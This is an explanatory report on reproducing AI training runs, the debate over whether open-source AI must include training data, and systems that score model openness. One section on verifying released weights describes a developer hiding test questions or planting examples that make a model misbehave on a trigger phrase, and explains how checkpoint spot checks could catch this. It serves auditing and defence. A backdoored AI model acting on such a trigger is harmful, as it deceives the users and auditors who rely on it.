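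Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices, does not guarantee that two training runs will match bit for bit, because adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the company's training software, treats using the same seed and matching every bit as separate goals. Deterministic training aims to match every bit by always adding the numbers in the same order.

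How much deterministic computation slows training depends on the software. Qiang and colleagues found that the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program, reduced the speed of the gradient calculation by up to 37.9%, because some processors had to wait for others. They rearranged the work to reduce the waiting, which made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast as before. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports a maximum speed loss of 25% for the newer FlashAttention-4. These figures apply to only one part of training. If that part took a fifth of the total time, a 37.9% loss of speed would lengthen the whole run by about 12%.

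DeepSeek had each processor store its results separately, then added them in a fixed order. *DeepSeek-V4* reports minimal loss of performance from this and similar changes. According to Qiang and colleagues, companies increasingly use deterministic training as standard practice.

Companies have their own reasons to want training runs that can be reproduced exactly. A software bug or faulty chip can corrupt a run for weeks before anyone notices, and small differences in loss are too noisy to reveal where the fault began. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues) instead compares two runs bit by bit, which is useful only if healthy runs match exactly. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) cites NVIDIA's October 2026 guide to deterministic pretraining with its Megatron Core software.

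The Waterloo group is therefore right to expect repeated runs to produce different weights with most existing software, but this need not remain true. A developer who wants an exact rerun to be possible has to plan for it. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a small study of fine-tuning, runs with the same seed did not match under the default settings. The deterministic mode made them match without slowing training, but its runs differed from the default ones from the first steps, so switching it on later would not have recovered the original weights.

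An exact rerun also requires details that a developer might consider too minor to publish. vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a set of instructions for repeating a reinforcement-learning run exactly, tells users to remove one software package, set three program options and define three environment variables. The number of GPUs can matter too. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) identifies splitting matrices across GPUs as an important source of differences. Its method keeps the order of addition the same for any split. Without something similar, a team with 64 GPUs could not exactly repeat a run that had used 1,024, even with all the data and code. An exact rerun therefore depends on knowing how the developer split the work, though for equivalent retraining those details may affect only the cost.

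### How much runs differ

When the goal is to retrain an equivalent model, tiny differences matter only if they grow into different behaviour. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) reports experiments on small language models in which reruns with the same seed differed by up to about 0.02 in loss. That difference changes the typical probability given to the correct next token by about 2%. In some less stable experiments, whether training stalled could depend on chance.

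That variation is at least five times the penalty that Luo and colleagues measured for 8-bit arithmetic. If their runs had varied as much, they could have learned nothing from a single comparison. But they found almost the same penalty at all five sizes, which would be very unlikely if the penalty were mostly noise. The two studies used different kinds of models, so the 0.02 figure cannot be applied to other projects.

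Researchers can deal with such variation by repeating the experiment. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) reports three seeds for each condition and relies on effects that are consistent across them, without claiming that its runs are repeatable bit for bit. At the prices above, three runs of the 32-billion-weight model would cost about $7.9 million. Developers of large models rarely spend that much to measure random variation between runs, so outsiders often don't know how close a rebuild should come to the original score.

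### Using a full release on a small budget

Few researchers can spend $2.6 million repeating someone else's work, so it is reasonable to ask how much the data and code would help them. Luo and colleagues at Tsinghua University share this concern, describing expensive but transparent releases as "open to the world but out of reach" for many small laboratories.

Some uses of a full release require little or no training. For example, researchers would like to search Qwen's data for test questions, which takes far less compute than training on it. Laboratories that can afford a large run can also use a full release to repeat the training, and if one of them publishes its results, everyone else can learn from them.

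Researchers can also train small models with the same code and data. In Luo and colleagues' experiments with five model sizes, the smallest run needed 3.81 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, which takes less than three hours and costs about $9 on an H100 at 40% utilisation. The largest needed 3.55 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, which costs roughly $810.

Small runs can mislead, however. DeepSeek's early reinforcement-learning experiments failed on smaller models before the method worked on larger ones. Luo and colleagues ran their 8-bit comparison with 20 training tokens per weight, but their main model used about 700, so they had to assume the advantage would carry over. Too little compute can also make a good method look bad, as Google complained in the dispute over its chip-placement program.

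Puro-2B is an attempt to make a complete pretraining run affordable. Luo and colleagues trained models with 2 billion weights on RTX 5090 chips, which NVIDIA sells to consumers for gaming. They released the data, code and weights, including several intermediate versions. They mainly compared their models with two of Alibaba's from 2024.

| Model | Training tokens | GPU-hours on RTX 5090 chips | Cost of computing | Average score on 15 tests |
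|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puro-2B, cheaper run | 0.92 trillion | 14,262 | $4,370 | 55.5 |
| Puro-2B, best run | 1.4 trillion | 22,514 | $6,890 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | | | | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | | | | 60.7 |

For less than $5,000, the team slightly exceeded the average score of a two-year-old model with 1.5 billion weights. The low price depends partly on the hardware. Luo and colleagues counted each GPU-hour at $0.31, which they calculated by spreading the cost of their own machines and electricity over five years. NVIDIA's licence terms restrict the rental of these chips, so other researchers may be unable to get that price. By the formula above, performing the same number of operations as the best run would cost about $38,000 on rented H100s at 40% utilisation.

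The figures also cover only the final training runs, not selecting and preparing data, failed attempts, evaluation or the researchers' time. A laboratory starting from nothing would spend much more, but one using the released data and recipe can skip much of that work. Yanfu Investments provided computing resources.

Puro-2B has a small private optimisation. The team modified NVIDIA's driver so that GPUs in different machines could exchange data directly, which more than doubled communication speed in a test with 24 GPUs. They say NVIDIA's licence prevents them from giving the details in their paper, though the paper cites a blog post on the subject by a team member. The recipe still works with the standard driver, but it runs more slowly and so costs more to reproduce.

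Researchers can save more by starting from a checkpoint. Luo and colleagues trained Puro-2B in two phases and ran the second phase several times from the same checkpoint, using between 60 billion and 960 billion tokens. The shortest run cost roughly $320 in computing. In the longest runs, putting each source's better material last gave an average score of 57.2, compared with 56.0 when the same data was shuffled.

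That comparison used one run of each kind, so chance may explain some of the difference. Luo and colleagues also warn that the material used late in training may contain test questions. They did not fully check the corpus, but they published it, so others can. They then used identical examples to fine-tune a model from the shuffled run and their best model, which combined the ordered data with a different ending to training. The best model kept its advantage, so contamination is less likely to be the whole explanation.

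Specialised models can require even less compute. Lin and colleagues used at most a handful of GPUs for most of the work on their search models. They also suggest labelling each published training step with the GPU-hours it needs, so that other researchers can see which steps they have the compute to repeat.

Cost remains a strong objection to complete reruns of the largest models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* concedes that, at 2026 prices, requiring most organisations to make a trillion-weight model fully reproducible would make little sense.

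### Checking that the published code produced the weights

A developer that publishes its weights, training data and code could still have trained on test questions and removed them from the data before publication, or added examples that make the model misbehave when a prompt contains a certain phrase. The release would look complete, and nobody could detect the deception by reading the code or looking through billions of weights.

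Retraining and comparing test scores would not settle the matter either, since OpenLLaMA matched Meta's models with different training data.

Software developers have a better test for ordinary programs. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. Projects such as Debian adopted the practice because an attacker who controls the computer that compiles a program can insert code that is not in the source. If independent people compile the program and all get the same file, this tampering is very hard to hide.

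*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* proposes extending the practice to AI models and sets out seven requirements:

1. The developer lists every input, including the exact data, settings, software and hardware. The Open Source Initiative's "data information" would not be enough, since similar data does not produce identical weights.
2. Training is deterministic. If that is impractical, the developer states in advance how large a difference is acceptable and how to test for it.
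3. The developer specifies the hardware, or supplies software that removes differences between chips.
4. Independent organisations repeat the work and publish fingerprints of the results. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes.
5. Systems that modify themselves keep a permanent record of each change.
6. Those systems remain reproducible after they change their own training code. The paper calls this a research target, because no existing design is known to achieve it.
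7. The checks are affordable, which means starting with small models and allowing inspectors to repeat only parts of a run.

Some evidence suggests that exact reconstruction is possible. The paper cites a team that exactly reproduced six open-source deep-learning models and one commercial model, though these were much smaller than today's large language models.

If a rerun produces the same fingerprint, the published materials are sufficient to produce the released weights. A different fingerprint is hard to interpret unless training was deterministic, because the developer may have hidden some data or the two runs may have added a few numbers in a different order. Allowing a small difference avoids false accusations, but could also let a developer hide a small change to the data.

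Partial checks would make verification much cheaper. If the developer of the 32-billion-weight model saved 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints and everything needed to resume training from each one, repeating the stretch between two consecutive checkpoints would take about 810 GPU-hours and cost $2,600. An inspector could repeat 20 randomly chosen stretches for about $53,000, or 2% of the cost of the full run.

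If the developer had used undisclosed data in a tenth of the stretches, 20 checks would catch at least one of them about 88% of the time. If it had used undisclosed data in only one stretch out of 1,000, the chance would be 2%. The method is good at finding widespread differences between the published recipe and the real one, but a developer could train on a small set of test questions with little risk of being caught. The developer would also have to publish fingerprints of all the checkpoints before learning which ones the inspector will check. Otherwise it could prepare convincing checkpoints for just those stretches.

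## The dispute over whether open-source AI must include its training data

Outsiders need the exact training data to repeat a training run exactly. The Open Source Initiative, an American non-profit, accepts a detailed description in place of some of that data. It set this rule in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024, and training data was the most disputed subject during drafting. Some critics think the rule gives up what made open source valuable, while others think the Initiative should not have defined open-source AI at all.

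### What the definition requires

The Open Source Initiative starts from four freedoms, which it took from the older definition of free software. People must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To study or modify a system, they need it in the preferred form for making modifications, which for an ordinary program is the source code. For a machine-learning system, the definition lists three things:

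1. *Parameters*, meaning the weights and similar settings, on terms that the Initiative approves.
2. *Code* for processing and filtering the data and for training, testing and running the system, including the settings used, under an approved licence.
3. *Data information*, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system".

Data information must include a complete description of all the training data, covering where it came from and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list all the training data that is publicly available or that others can get from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to find it. A developer who releases only weights and calls them open source has to meet the same requirements.

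The code requirement is demanding. To meet it, Meta would have had to publish the filter settings that RedPajama's makers guessed, and DeepSeek would have had to publish the clipping limits that ByteDance's team did not have.

The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data into four classes and explains what a developer must do with each. Its account is not quite the same as the definition's own text:

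| Class of data | Duty in the definition's text | Duty in the Initiative's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy, change and reshare it | Describe it; if it is publicly available, list where to get it | Share it |
| Public: anyone can inspect it while it stays online | Describe it and list where to get it | Disclose it, with full details of where to get it |
| Obtainable: others can get it, perhaps for a fee | Describe it and list where to get it | Disclose it, with full details of where to get it |
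| Unshareable: the developer cannot pass it on, for reasons it can explain | Describe it completely | Describe it in detail |

Suppose a company writes a million practice problems, owns them outright and keeps them private. The definition's text seems to require only a complete description of them. But the answers include all legally shareable training data in the preferred form, so on that reading the company would not meet the definition. Later statements do not settle which reading is right. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) accepts detailed information only when the developer cannot distribute the data, but in September 2026 the Initiative described the duty as releasing either the data or a detailed account of it.

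### The drafts and the vote on training data

Critics often attack the phrase "same or similar data", which does not appear in the final definition. It comes from draft 0.0.8, which required enough information for a skilled person to recreate an equivalent system "using the same or similar data". The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* defends that draft. The first release candidate, the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition*, no longer contained the phrase and required a "detailed" description of the data. The final version requires a "complete" one. Some supporters also missed the change. ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available* (2024) quotes Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla praising the finished definition in the words of the draft.

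Dropping the phrase did not remove the critics' objection, because nobody needs identical data to build an equivalent system. Without the phrase, the final text also does not specify what data the skilled person is supposed to use.

The data rule took this form because of how the definition was drafted. According to the Open Source Initiative, its board set a deadline of October 2024 and required that the definition include existing systems as positive examples. In early 2024, volunteers in four groups voted on which components people need in order to use, study, modify and share a system. Each group considered one system: Llama 2, BLOOM, Pythia or OpenCV, a computer-vision library. Training code and weights came out as "required", code for preparing data as "likely required", and training datasets as "maybe required". The Initiative set the cutoff just above "maybe required", which excluded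 the datasets. It says the cutoff was arbitrary and was meant to test whether a definition without the datasets would let in systems that were clearly not open source.

The vote is weak evidence about what researchers need. The groups were small and mixed, and the Llama 2 group included two Meta employees and Mo Zhou, a Debian developer who later led opposition to the rule. The Initiative records complaints that voting was the wrong method and that its selection of volunteers was biased.

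### The critics' argument

The main objection can be set out in five steps:

1. People can study and modify a system as freely as its makers only if they have it in the form the makers would use.
2. For a trained model, that form includes the training data.
3. The definition accepts a description in place of some of the data.
4. With only a description, outsiders can at best train a similar model. They cannot repeat the run exactly or search the data for a particular document.
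5. The definition therefore lets developers call a system open source without providing the preferred form.

The third and fourth steps are correct, so most of the argument is about the second. Security writer Bruce Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (2024), treats the training data as the model's source code. A participant in the Initiative's online forum, in *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition [RFC]*, illustrates the idea with the open-source database PostgreSQL. Anyone with PostgreSQL's source code could compile it again if every compiled copy vanished, but nobody outside Meta could rebuild Llama's weights if every copy of them vanished.

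The example is good, although even Meta might not get the same weights if it retrained the model. The Initiative similarly says that developers themselves struggle to repeat training reliably. But this difficulty does not answer the complaint about study, because a researcher can search a dataset for test questions without retraining anything.

In the Debian mailing-list thread *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025), the contributor Aigars Mahinovs argues that the trained model is itself the preferred form for modification, because people modify models by fine-tuning them. If he is right, the Open Source Initiative requires too much, since people who fine-tune a model need neither the original training code nor a description of the data.

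The Initiative's position falls between these two and is harder to defend than either. It says that practitioners do not necessarily use the training data when they modify a trained model, yet it requires the training code, which is mainly useful for training again. If retraining counts as modification, it is unclear why the preferred form should include the code but not the data. The Initiative answers that people can run the code on other data, or retrain without the private part. They can produce a new model that way, but they can't remove one source from the original mix and measure what changed.

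Forum participants also argued over a comparison with system libraries, the shared components that an operating system supplies to programs. The free-software movement has long accepted free programs that depend on proprietary libraries, and some people wanted to treat private training data the same way. A reply in *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data* points out that users can run the free text editor Emacs on Apple's proprietary macOS and check what it does, whereas a model's output depends on its training data. The reply seems right, because replacing a library with an equivalent one should leave a program's behaviour unchanged, but replacing a model's training data produces a different model.

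### The Software Freedom Conservancy and Debian

Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity that supports free-software projects, wrote one of the best-known criticisms of the definition in the week of its release. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (2024), he objects that the definition does not require developers to enable the public to reproduce the scientific process of building a system. He blames the decision that existing systems had to be able to meet the definition, which he thinks gave too much influence to people who would profit from the label.

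Kühn is less certain about what should replace the rule. He considers public, freely licensed training data the ideal and the preferred form for modification, but he does not know whether it is the only acceptable option, and he expects the question to take at least a decade to settle. He therefore wanted the Initiative to reissue its text as recommendations. He notes that the original Open Source Definition came at least twelve years after industry had widely adopted some free programs. He also asks why painters, novelists and musicians, whose work ends up in training data, had no part in the drafting.

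Debian needed a rule on AI models because it has to decide which files to distribute. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) sets out a proposal that Zhou made in April 2025 and eight other members seconded. It would have kept any model released without its original training data or program out of "main", the part of Debian's archive for software that meets the project's guidelines on freedom. Zhou called the release of such models generous and a great contribution, and left open whether they could go in the "non-free" section. He withdrew the proposal, so it did not become Debian policy.

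A supporter of requiring training data, replying in the thread *General Resolution* (2025), named the cost of hosting raw data as a main argument against the requirement. This is a real difficulty for large language models, since Olmo 3's training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens would fill about 24 terabytes at roughly four bytes per token. The same supporter cited Debian's part in getting the Qt software library relicensed in 2000 as evidence that a strict project can change what developers release. But while a company can relicense a library it owns, a developer who trained on web pages would need permission from a very large number of people to release that data.

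### Perens and Brock

Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, and Amanda Brock, who heads the British advocacy group OpenUK, are also critics. Neither based their criticism on missing data when Marco Fioretti interviewed them in 2025 for FOSS Force, a free-software news site.

Perens's main concern was that users become contributors if an AI system remembers their conversations, and that many would not want their contributions made public. This is a problem for a service that learns from its users, but less so for downloaded weights, which do not change when someone talks to the model. Perens also observed that the Initiative had hoped to reduce open-washing and was still complaining about it a year later. That is true, but nobody can tell whether the definition made a difference without counts of open-washing cases from before and after it.

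Brock thinks the existing Open Source Definition was enough and that adding another has weakened it. As evidence, she mentioned a report sponsored by Meta whose authors invented their own definitions for open-source AI and open-source software. She would apply existing definitions to software and data separately and add new ones only where none exist, such as for models. OpenUK avoids the term "open source AI" where it can.

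### The Initiative's replies

The Open Source Initiative argues against requiring the release of all training data, partly because developers may lawfully train on some data that they may not lawfully share. The Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia, went offline after a copyright complaint in the United States, though sharing it appears to be legal in Japan. If open-source status depended on access to the data, Pythia might be open source only in Japan, and a court ruling could end the open-source status of a model that other people had already built into their products. Some training methods also produce no dataset to publish. In federated learning, for example, each participant trains on its own data and sends back only changes to the weights.

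These are good reasons to exempt data that developers cannot share, but they don't justify withholding practice problems that a company owns. The Initiative could resolve much of the disagreement by putting the stricter rule from its answers into the definition.

A definition of open-source AI could also require developers to disclose more about the public web pages they train on. A critic in the forum thread *Open Weights or Open Source AI?* suggests publishing the address, date and fingerprint of every page used. Anyone could then download the pages and check whether the text had changed, and the developer would not have to redistribute anything. The list would also show how much of the original data had been deleted, though it could not restore those pages.

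The second reply is that requiring full training data would limit open-source AI to systems trained on open data, which the Initiative considers a tiny niche. Such systems do exist, including Olmo 3 and Apertus. Under a stricter rule, developers could still release other models, but they would lose the name "open source" and any reputation or legal relief that comes with it.

Finally, the Initiative can point out that most releases fail even its present test. Volunteers set out to review 13 systems against drafts of the definition and reached these results:

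| Result | Systems |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder, T5 |
| Would probably pass with different licence terms | BLOOM, StarCoder2, Falcon |
| Failed | Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2, Mixtral |

The test clearly excludes some famous open-weight models, but it is less certain how reliably people can apply it. Most reviewers could not finish their reviews because they could not find the necessary documents, and the Initiative says the results are not certifications. The Initiative also said, in its defence of draft 0.0.8, that Falcon would fail even with a suitable licence because its developer had not shared data information, but later listed Falcon among the systems that needed only new terms to pass.

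The results also provide little evidence about the disputed exception, because the makers of Pythia and OLMo published their datasets. None of the systems that passed is a medical model trained on private records, which is the Initiative's usual example of why the exception is needed.

### What open weights allow, according to the Initiative

In September 2026 the Open Source Initiative compared its definition of open-source AI with open-weight releases, which many large companies had been defending in public. It agreed that open weights let people run a model on their own machines or choose a company to host it, and fine-tune it while keeping control of their own data. But it said people can modify the model only to a limited degree, and cannot fully study it without the code and either the training data or information about that data.

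The Initiative cites Chang and colleagues' experiment with invented facts as an example of such study, and says it was possible only because OLMo is open-source AI. But the experiment relied on OLMo's original training text, and a developer could satisfy the definition by merely describing data that can't be shared. The same experiment would then be impossible, so the example supports fully open models better than it supports the definition.

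### A medical model with confidential records

Suppose a group of hospitals trains a model to warn doctors of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, using the records of 500,000 patients. The patients agreed to this use but not to publication of their records. The group releases the weights, a complete description of the records, and all the processing and training code, but not the records themselves. It reports that the model caught 850 of 1,000 sepsis cases in a test.

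This release should qualify as open source under the definition. Another hospital could test the weights on its own patients, fine-tune them, or convert its own records to the same format and train a new model. A university without access to patient records could not train such a model, so whether a skilled person can build an equivalent system depends partly on where that person works.

Suppose the second hospital trains its own model, which catches only 75% of cases. Its patients may be different, its records may be worse, or the original test may have been flawed. The published code might show that the first group divided its records by hospital visit instead of by patient, so the same person could appear in both the training and test data. If 400 of the 1,000 test cases came from patients who were also in the training data, and the original model caught all of them, it caught only 450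 of the other 600, which is also 75%.

The code would show that this could have happened. Someone would have to count the patients in the records to find out how often it did. The original group could do this and publish the number, but only if it thought to look. A description of the data contains only what its writers noticed, so outside researchers most need the data itself when the writers have missed something.

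The Initiative is right that this release is far more useful than weights alone and that demanding the records would be unreasonable, but the critics are right that outsiders still cannot study the model as thoroughly as its makers can. The release has a good claim to be called open source if the term means that people are free to build on the work. It falls short if the term means that they can check how the developers got their result, even though the developers have a good reason for withholding the records.

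The critics have the better argument if the model instead learned from medical articles that anyone may copy. The hospitals could then no longer cite privacy as a reason to withhold the set they used. If they only described the articles and said where to find them, they might still satisfy the definition's text, though the Initiative's answers would require them to share the data.

### A yes-or-no label or a matter of degree

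People who agree about training data can still disagree about whether openness should be a matter of degree. In 2025 the Open Source Initiative's executive director, Stefano Maffulli, described open source as a "binary gate threshold". The free operating systems Linux and BSD have different kinds of licence, but both qualify. The Initiative thinks that lawmakers need a definite line, because some laws treat open-source systems differently, and that "open source" becomes a marketing term without one.

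Zhou's proposal also drew a definite line, but in a different place. Brock rejects a single line for AI. In The New Stack's *The Open Source AI Definition What the Critics Say* (2024), she compares AI to "cloud" and "mobile", product categories that nobody needed to define this way. In the same article, Julien Sobrier of the security company Endor Labs notes that a model has many components, including its training set, weights and the programs that train and test it.

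A pass-or-fail test of whether a model is open source omits details that researchers need. BLOOM and Grok both fail, but BLOOM fails only because of its licence. OLMo and the invented sepsis model would both pass, although only OLMo's data can be searched. Researchers can use a list of the released components to see which kinds of reproduction are possible.

Grading openness by degree also has a drawback. If every release is open to some degree, every company can use the word, and it will advertise the parts it loses least by publishing. A yes-or-no label at least lets someone say a company's claim is false. The two methods can be combined by publishing a list of components and reserving "open source" for releases that include certain ones. Debian's archive already has more than two categories. According to a commenter on LWN, a Linux news site, a rival proposal by Thorsten Glaser would have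 allowed some models into "contrib", a section for free software that depends on non-free material, with their training data stored in "non-free". The Initiative accepts that other organisations may set stricter standards on top of its own.

A yes-or-no label also needs an authority that people accept. Perens says most AI companies have not accepted the Initiative as that authority, and gives Meta as the clearest example. Kühn points out that the Initiative never secured a trademark on "open source" and so cannot stop companies from using the words. Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who writes about software licences, notes in *OSI AI* (2024) that the Initiative called its text the industry's "first" definition, which implies that others will follow.

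### Attempts at revision

The Open Source Initiative has not yet replaced version 1.0 of its definition. A conference listing, All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025), promised news of recommendations to the Initiative's board for an updated version. The Initiative was still consulting a year later, when its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) announced small meetings on the definition's future in Raleigh on 21 October 2026 and Barcelona on 27 October, where participants could repeat what they heard but not who said it. The Initiative's website still listed version 1.0 when its *ATO 2026* (2026) appeared on 1 December.

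Kühn predicted in 2024 that the definition would be hard to tighten because the Initiative would have to withdraw the label from systems that had already earned it. Pythia and OLMo would probably keep the label under a stricter data rule. Tightening the definition will become harder if more developers rely on the exception.

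## Scoring systems for openness and what they have found

A list of released components shows which kinds of reproduction are possible, but comparing a hundred models that way takes a lot of reading. Several groups have built tools that turn such a list into a score, rank or class. Their results often differ, partly because the tools count different things and treat missing items differently.

### Fourteen dimensions, each open, partial or closed

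Liesenfeld and Dingemanse divide openness into 14 dimensions. Five concern the availability of the training code and of the data and weights for both the base model and the finished assistant. Six concern documentation: the code, the architecture, a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a model card (a standard summary of a model) and a datasheet (a standard description of a dataset). The last three are a packaged version, an API (which lets other programs use the model) and the licence.

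An open dimension earns 1 point, a partly open one 0.5 and a closed one nothing. The 14 dimensions count equally, so the maximum score is 14. For example, *How Open Are Open Models?*, a summary of the survey, explains that an API is only partly open if users must register.

In 2024 Liesenfeld and Dingemanse applied this scheme to 40 text generators and six image generators described as open. OLMo 7B Instruct came first among the text generators with 12 open dimensions and one partly open, for a score of 12.5. Roughly the bottom third offered weights and little else, and some of these scored barely higher than ChatGPT, the closed reference point. Models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral were all in the lower ranks. Among the image generators, only Stable Diffusion was open enough for outsiders to examine its training data, and they found legal problems and disturbing content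 in it.

The survey also shows that the number of models that count as open depends heavily on the test. Almost half of the text generators pass if downloadable weights are enough, but only a handful pass if developers must also explain how they trained the model to follow instructions.

The survey grew into the European Open Source AI Index, which a small team at Radboud University in the Netherlands runs with help from volunteers. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) compare it to the World Press Freedom Index, which also combines several measures into one ranking. In August 2026 the index listed 123 text systems, apparently from most to least open. YuLan, a Chinese university model, came first, followed by Apertus, BLOOMZ and OLMo. By then the index showed 12 dimensions, which did not include the packaged version or the API.

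### Three classes with no partial credit

White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, separate two properties that the word "open" often combines. A release is complete if it includes all the parts of the model's development. A part is open if its licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. The framework lists 17 components, three of them optional, and sorts releases into three classes. Le Hors (2026), in *MOT*, a presentation by one of the leaders of the project, summarises what each class allows:

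| Class | Required components it adds | What users can do |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card | Use the model in a product, fine-tune it |
| II, Open Tooling | Training, inference and evaluation code, evaluation data | Understand the training process, check benchmark claims |
| I, Open Science | Research paper, training datasets, data-processing code, intermediate checkpoints | Audit the whole process, reproduce a similar model |

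To qualify for a class, a release must include every component required for that class and the classes below it. White and colleagues argue that this system is more useful than a calculated score because developers can see what to publish next.

The classes correspond fairly well to different kinds of reproduction. Class I provides most of what researchers need for equivalent retraining. Class III does not guarantee that they can re-evaluate the model under the original conditions, because developers do not have to publish their evaluation code until Class II.

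Licences matter more here than in the European index. A single usage restriction on the weights keeps a model out of all three classes, whatever else its developer publishes. White and colleagues cite a finding that about 65% of the models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, have no licence, so those models would not qualify either.

The 2024 paper makes an exception for training datasets, which may have any licence or none. This is sensible, since a developer who trains on web pages usually doesn't own them and can't license them to others. But Le Hors says that every component must have an open licence and mentions no exceptions. If that is now the rule, few large language models could reach Class I.

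The rule can also reward a developer for publishing less. White and colleagues allow a developer to remove a component with an unsuitable licence and accept a lower class. A company whose evaluation data is free for research but not for commercial use could qualify for Class III by withdrawing that data, which would leave researchers worse off.

### Grading DeepSeek-R1 and Olmo 3.1 Think

DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model and Olmo 3.1 Think is fully open, so a good scoring system should separate them clearly. The European Open Source AI Index's *main-database* contains the rules for awarding each mark, and its *DeepSeek-R1* entry (December 2025) and *OLMo* entry (April 2026) give notes on each dimension. Applying the rules to these notes gives the marks below, though a few are matters of judgement and the index's own marks may differ.

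| Dimension | DeepSeek-R1 | Olmo 3.1 Think |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's data | Closed: only the size and languages are known | Open |
| Finished model's data | Closed: only a number of examples is known | Open |
| Base model's weights | Open | Open |
| Finished model's weights | Open | Open |
| Training code | Closed: none in the model's repository | Open |
| Code documentation | Closed: no code to document | Open |
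| Architecture and training set-up | Partial: described in fair detail | Open |
| Preprint | Partial: covers the methods but not the data | Open |
| Peer-reviewed paper | Closed: none found | Partial: a conference paper older than the model |
| Model card | Partial: a basic summary | Open |
| Datasheet | Closed | Open |
| Licence | Partial: an open-source licence for R1, DeepSeek's own for the base model | Open |
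| **Total out of 12** | **4** | **11.5** |

Some of R1's marks are too low. *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper in September 2025, but in December the entry still listed no peer-reviewed paper. The journal version also came with samples of the training data. DeepSeek had released several pieces of its training software, though not in R1's repository. Raising the marks on these three dimensions to "partial" would bring R1's score to 5.5, still less than half of Olmo's.

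Olmo's licence mark is also questionable. Full marks require everything, including the data, to have a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. White and colleagues point out that those licences are meant for software and that datasets need data licences, which the Initiative does not approve. Read literally, the rule would deny full marks to a developer who chose the right kind of licence for its data.

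The Model Openness Framework needs a different table, because every required component either counts or does not:

| Class | Component | DeepSeek-R1 | Olmo 3.1 Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Architecture and final weights | Yes | Yes |
| III | Technical report and evaluation results | Yes | Yes |
| III | Model card | Yes, though basic | Yes |
| III | Data card | No | Yes |
| II | Training code | No | Yes |
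| II | Inference code | Yes | Yes |
| II | Evaluation code | None listed | Yes |
| II | Evaluation data | Standard tests, which developers only have to name | Standard tests |
| I | Research paper | Yes, since September 2025 | Yes |
| I | Training datasets | No | Yes |
| I | Data-processing code | No | Yes |
| I | Intermediate checkpoints | None listed | Yes |

Some of the evidence on Olmo's code comes from earlier generations. Ai2's list *awesome open source lms* includes evaluation code and a data-processing toolkit for OLMo 2, and Ai2's *Open Language Model* describes inference code and training logs for the first OLMo. Olmo 3.1 Think belongs in Class I if the exception for datasets still applies.

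R1 has no data card, so by the framework's table it should not even reach Class III, but Smith and colleagues report that it was classified as Class III in January 2025. White and colleagues let developers combine documents, and they recommend what a data card should contain without strictly requiring it. Whoever graded R1 may have accepted the few remarks about data in DeepSeek's technical report as a data card. LF AI & Data, the foundation that runs the project, describes its online tool as producing a "self-service score", so the score depends heavily on who fills in the form.

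Whether R1 has a class thus depends on a short data card that DeepSeek could write in an afternoon and that would hardly help anyone retrain the model. The card would earn at most half a point or a point in the European index, which seems closer to its real value.

The two systems disagree even more about BLOOMZ, the instruction-following version of BLOOM. Its makers published the data, code and weights, and the European index ranks it third. White and colleagues put BLOOM outside all three classes of their framework because its licence forbids some uses, yet R1, which ranks 66th in the index, officially has a class. The index is the better guide for a researcher who wants to study training data, while a company that needs permission for any commercial use has good reason to prefer the framework.

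Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), writing for the European index, placed DeepSeek's models in the middle for openness, above some famous rivals but too closed for serious auditing. This fits R1's rank of 66th out of 123. A middle rank requires little openness, since R1's data and training code are both missing.

### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index found

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities, scores companies instead of individual releases. It covers 13 companies and uses 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a company's main model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model and its evaluation, and 36 concern how people use it and what the company does about misuse. A company can therefore earn many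 points for disclosures unrelated to reproducing its model.

The index scores companies on what they disclose, so a company can score well without releasing its data. For example, one indicator is whether the company names the five largest public datasets used to build the model, and another is whether it describes the data well enough for outsiders to replicate it.

| Companies | Average score |
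|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |
| All 13 | 41 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14.

Based on the published scores, the five open-weight developers averaged about 50 and the eight closed ones about 35. IBM and AI21 Labs raised the open-weight average with a mean score of 81. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, below the closed developers' average. Whether a company publishes its weights is therefore not a reliable sign of whether it will explain how it made them.

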